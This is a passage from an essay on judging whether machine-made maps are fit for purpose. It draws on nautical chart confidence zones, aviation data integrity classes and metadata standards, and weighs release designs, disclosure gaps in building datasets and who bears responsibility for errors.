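Suppose an agency wants to route ambulances with a machine-made road map that has 2,000 river crossings. The worst credible error is a false bridge. An inspector checks 300 random crossings and finds no false ones, which puts the error rate below about 1%. At 1%, ambulances could still be routed to 20 bridges that don't exist. The same map may be good enough for estimating how much road is under floodwater, because 20 short bridges would barely change the total. The agency could release the map for flood estimates now, and for ambulances once somebody has checked the other 1,700 crossings. It could also remove the unchecked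 crossings from the routing network and accept some long detours.

Evidence that a map is fit for one use may not show that it is fit for another. Balogun and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not show whether any building dataset is suitable for land registers or other work that depends on individual buildings. Those uses need authoritative local checks.

### Zones of confidence on nautical charts

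National hydrographic offices make official nautical charts, and the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) sets common standards for them. On electronic charts, every area with depths belongs to a zone of confidence, which mariners can use to judge how good the survey was. The table lists the classes from IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2023). The error limits apply at 95% confidence.

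| Class | Position error | Depth error | Depth error at 10 m | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | 0.6 m | Full, with significant features measured |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.2 m | Full, with significant features measured |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.2 m | Partial; uncharted hazards unlikely but possible |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | 2.5 m | Partial; expect some wrong depths |
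| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Worse than C | Partial; expect some badly wrong depths |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Suppose a ship needs 8 metres of water and the chart shows 10. In an A1 zone the true depth should be at least 9.4 metres, so the ship can pass. In a C zone it could be 7.5 metres, and the ship could run aground.

Under the IHO's rule, an area has to meet every criterion for its class. If a survey measured depths to within half a metre but left gaps between its lines, the area can't be classed above B. This prevents one strength from hiding a serious weakness, as it can in an F1 score. A building map with 95% precision and 60% recall has a respectable F1 of 0.74, but a rule like the IHO's would grade it on the 40% of buildings it missed.

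The zones must also cover all the charted depths without gaps, and unassessed water has its own class, so a mariner can tell a poor survey from an unassessed one. Most building maps don't make this distinction for their blank areas.

Hydrographic offices can lower a chart's grade even when they have no new depths. After the 2011 tsunami, Japan temporarily classed the affected waters as D until new surveys were complete. The Netherlands considers a downgrade when a scheduled resurvey is overdue. Publishers of building maps could do the same after a flood, marking the district as doubtful on the first day, before they have images clear enough to redraw it.

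The grades help only if mariners understand them. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* describes an IHO questionnaire completed by more than 600 mariners, who did not understand the grades well, disliked them and could not base adequate decisions on them. The newer chart standard, S-101, keeps an overall grade but also rates position, depth and coverage separately, and records how likely the seabed is to change. When an office converts an old chart, the seabed rating defaults to "unlikely to change", which would be dangerous to leave uncorrected in a shifting estuary.

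### Depths estimated from satellite images

In clear, shallow water, sunlight reflects off the seabed, and software can estimate the depth from the colours in a satellite image. Some methods use machine-learning models trained on depths measured by ships. IHO's *Guidance to Satellite-Derived Bathymetry* (2024) explains why these estimates need care. A model's estimates can't be more accurate than its training data, and a model that works in one bay may fail in another with murkier water or a darker bottom. Dense seagrass in shallow water can look like deep water. Each pixel gets a single depth, roughly the average across the area it covers, so a narrow rock may not show up.

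The IHO considers it essential to compare these depths with independent survey data before anyone uses them for navigation. The comparison data must be accurate, cover the full range of depths and seabed types, and come from a time when the seabed was probably the same as in the image. Depths copied from an old chart are generally not good enough. If a model also needs survey data for training, the office has to keep the training and test depths separate. Estimates without this comparison can still help with planning and other uses where safety doesn't depend on them.

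Charts must also mark satellite-derived depths clearly so that mariners know they did not come from a standard survey. The UK puts them in class C, together with depths that sailors measured with a weighted line. Many hydrographic offices use satellite estimates mainly to identify water too shallow for ships. This is a sensible use because a ship only takes a longer route if the software marks deep water as shallow, but it may hit a reef that the software marks as deep water.

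### Integrity classes in aviation

ICAO sorts aviation data into three integrity classes according to how likely corrupted data is to put a flight severely at risk, with the potential for catastrophe. In the UK, *The Aviation Safety (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations 2021* (2021) attaches legal duties to each class.

| Class | Chance that corrupted data would severely endanger a flight | Duty under the UK regulations |
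|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | Avoid corruption throughout processing |
| Essential | Low | Prevent corruption at every stage, with extra safeguards as needed |
| Critical | High | Prevent corruption at every stage, and fully offset any faults that a thorough analysis of the system finds |

These definitions set priorities but no numerical error rate, and the UK regulations require providers to deal with errors in critical and essential data first. Road maps could use the same principle. A bridge on the only road to a clinic would be critical, and a private driveway would be routine, even though the same model drew both.

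Integrity mostly concerns what happens to data after it is created. ICAO recommends error-detecting codes, which are short numbers calculated from the data. If a digit later changes, the data no longer matches its code. These codes can't detect mistakes in the original data, so if a model places a radio mast 300 metres from its true position, the code will still match. ICAO therefore also suggests comparing data with an independent source, processing it through separate systems, and testing critical data in use, for example with a check flight.

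For automated work, ICAO recommends systems that record every action. The UK regulations require providers to ensure their software doesn't harm data quality, and to record who did what to the data and when. Somebody else must independently verify anything entered by hand. If software calculates new data from existing data, the provider must first verify and validate the existing data, unless they come from an authoritative source. A road network derived from an unchecked road mask would not meet this requirement.

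ICAO's record for an obstacle, such as a mast, has 25 attributes, 22 of which are mandatory. The attributes include the originator, the source, the date, and the accuracy of the position and elevation, with a confidence level for each accuracy figure.

### What machine-made maps publish

ISO 19157, the international standard on map quality, provides a common format for this kind of information. A quality report lists the part of the data tested, what was measured, the method and the result. An entry might read "false buildings, highland district, 300 outlines compared with a field survey, 10%". The publisher can also report whether the result meets a stated requirement. However, a publisher can still follow the format while testing the whole country at once and reporting only the average, which would hide the error rate in the highlands.

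Producers of machine-made datasets vary widely in what they disclose. Google discloses more than many, but its Open Buildings dataset still lacks much of the information that the IHO expects to accompany satellite-derived depths.

| Information | IHO minimum for satellite-derived depths | Google Open Buildings, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Image date | Date and time of every image used | Month in which the model ran, May 2023 |
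| Image identity | Satellite and scene number | Not given for each building |
| Software | Method, name and version | Dataset version, with a technical report on the first one |
| Uncertainty | An error estimate in metres for each depth | A confidence score for each building |
| Testing | Whether the producer used validation data, and how | Precision thresholds for each map cell |
| Known problems | Comments on that dataset | A general list of typical errors |

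Google's model ran in May 2023, so every image used for the current release is more than three years old. Google suggests looking through old images in Google Earth Pro to judge how up to date the data for an area is, but this doesn't show which image the model used.

A recent release date can also mislead. Overture updates its building data every month, but Balogun and colleagues note that the data come from sources with mixed dates, not from a single set of images. An outline in the July 2026 release may come from an image taken many years earlier. The Global Building Atlas, released in 2025, relies mainly on images from 2019.

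Information about omissions is even harder to find. Google publishes recall for its test images, broken down by building density, but its table for each map cell covers only precision, so an agency can't look up how many homes a stricter threshold would remove in its area. Users can tell that Google processed a region only if the map shows buildings there, so a blank area may be either empty or unprocessed. Datasets also rarely record whether a person has reviewed a particular building, or state which uses the data are unsuitable for.

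### Four ways to release a map

The release design determines which errors reach users and who removes them. Suppose a district has 100,000 buildings. A model draws 110,000 outlines, of which 88,000 match real buildings. A stricter confidence threshold leaves 80,000 outlines, of which 74,000 match real buildings. Reviewers spend 10 seconds on each outline, recognise 80% of the false ones and reject 1% of the real ones.

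| Release design | False outlines | Omitted buildings | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with scores | 22,000 | 12,000 | None |
| Only outlines above the threshold | 6,000 | 26,000 | None |
| Only reviewed outlines | 4,400 | 12,880 | 306 hours before release |
| Staged, on the first day | 6,000 | 26,000 | None yet |
| Staged, after review | 9,200 | 12,140 | 83 hours after release |

Publishing everything is quick and lets each agency choose a threshold for its own purpose, but it leaves the filtering to users, some of whom will skip it. The mariners' answers give reason for concern, since those users were professionals with a strong interest in knowing how reliable their charts were. Scores can also be lost when someone copies the outlines into another map, as happens with source tags.

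Applying a threshold takes the publisher almost no effort, but in this example it more than doubles the omissions. Houses built of local earth and stone would probably be left out most often.

Reviewing every outline leaves the fewest false buildings on the map, but it would take four people working 35 hours a week about two weeks. That may be acceptable for a population map but is far too long after an earthquake.

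A staged release publishes the high-scoring outlines at once and adds the others after review. It takes about a quarter of the work because reviewers check only the 30,000 doubtful outlines. The second stage adds 3,200 false buildings that reviewers approve by mistake. None of the four designs recovers the 12,000 buildings that the model never outlined, so someone still has to search the blank areas.

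Staged release also needs a way to withdraw mistakes. Google keeps earlier versions of its data available, so users can return to one if an update is worse. But a rollback doesn't correct copies of the data in other maps. OpenStreetMap had removed the slur over New York City weeks before Mapbox's customers saw it. Aviation reduces this problem by making significant planned changes take effect on common dates and sending separate notices about urgent ones.

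ICAO's notice about volcanic ash is a good model for releasing maps in emergencies. The sender should issue it as soon as an eruption or ash cloud is reported, without waiting for complete information. If nobody knows which volcano produced the ash, the sender writes "unknown" in the fields that identify the volcano. The notice is valid for at most 24 hours. A damage map could work the same way, marking every building under cloud as "unknown" and expiring at a set time so that responders have to fetch the checked version. HOT came close to this in Venezuela when it shared unchecked predictions early.

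### Who is responsible for an error

Google suggests using Open Buildings for humanitarian response and vaccination planning, and the UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange offers extracts for 20 countries. But the dataset's terms exclude liability for all damages, including pain and suffering, as far as the law allows, so the disclaimer's effect varies between countries. The disclaimer is also addressed only to people who use the data. A family that a vaccination team misses has not accepted the terms and will probably never learn which dataset omitted its house.

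A broad disclaimer is understandable for a free dataset whose publisher can't control how people use it. Without one, Google might not publish the data. But it leaves most of the practical responsibility to the agency that chooses the map, which often lacks the information about dates and omissions that it needs to choose well.

The bridge cases in North Carolina and Uttar Pradesh don't settle the question for navigation either, because the reports cover only how they began.

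Aviation divides responsibility more clearly. Under the UK regulations, an organisation that supplies data must keep monitoring the data after publication and report anything incorrect to the information service. When it commissions data, the agreement must require the originator to identify any limits on the data's use. ICAO adds that its procedures do not relieve users of responsibility for checking accuracy. Map publishers could adopt a similar division without waiting for a law. The model's developer would disclose image dates and known weaknesses, the organisation that merges the data would preserve that information, and the aid agency would test the map in the district where it works.

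A publisher has to consider more than accuracy. Google left out conflict zones, which may protect residents but also deprives aid agencies of data. Sharing data on these areas privately with vetted agencies could reduce both harms, although an agency could still leak it.

### Would strict rules leave poor regions unmapped?

A rule that blocks a map until it passes a demanding test is hardest to meet where reference data, local reviewers and money are scarce, and those places often have the worst existing maps. Laporte, Dolou and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint about nautical charts in *Thirty Years of Satellite Derived Bathymetry*. They write that charts with satellite-derived depths still had difficulty gaining recognition as valid navigation documents thirty years after such depths first appeared in national charts. Most of the paper's authors work for a company, ARGANS, but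 the IHO also considers the method especially useful in uncharted waters, before a ship has surveyed them.

A single standard for every use is hard to justify, because even a flawed machine-made map can improve on hand-drawn ones like those around Lake Chad. A fair test compares a new map with the one people would otherwise use.

This argument gives much weaker support for releasing maps without checks. Residents of poor regions are also harmed when a map shows a false bridge or misses a hamlet, and they may have fewer ways to report the error. A nautical charting office can publish poor data without presenting them as good. Norway, for example, has not surveyed large areas around Svalbard with modern equipment but still charts them, mostly as class D.

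A rough map can also guide the surveys that improve it. *Satellite-Derived Bathymetry and CHS Iterative Process* (2026) describes how the Canadian Hydrographic Service produces satellite-derived depths for planning surveys, then updates them with soundings from other vessels. An aid agency could similarly send its first field teams to check the hamlets on a machine-generated map, and publish what they find before anyone uses the map to allocate vaccine.

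Grades alone won't protect users who ignore or misunderstand them, so software should apply the grades where it can. If the map records that nobody has checked a bridge, a route planner can keep ambulances off it even if the driver doesn't know the grading system exists.
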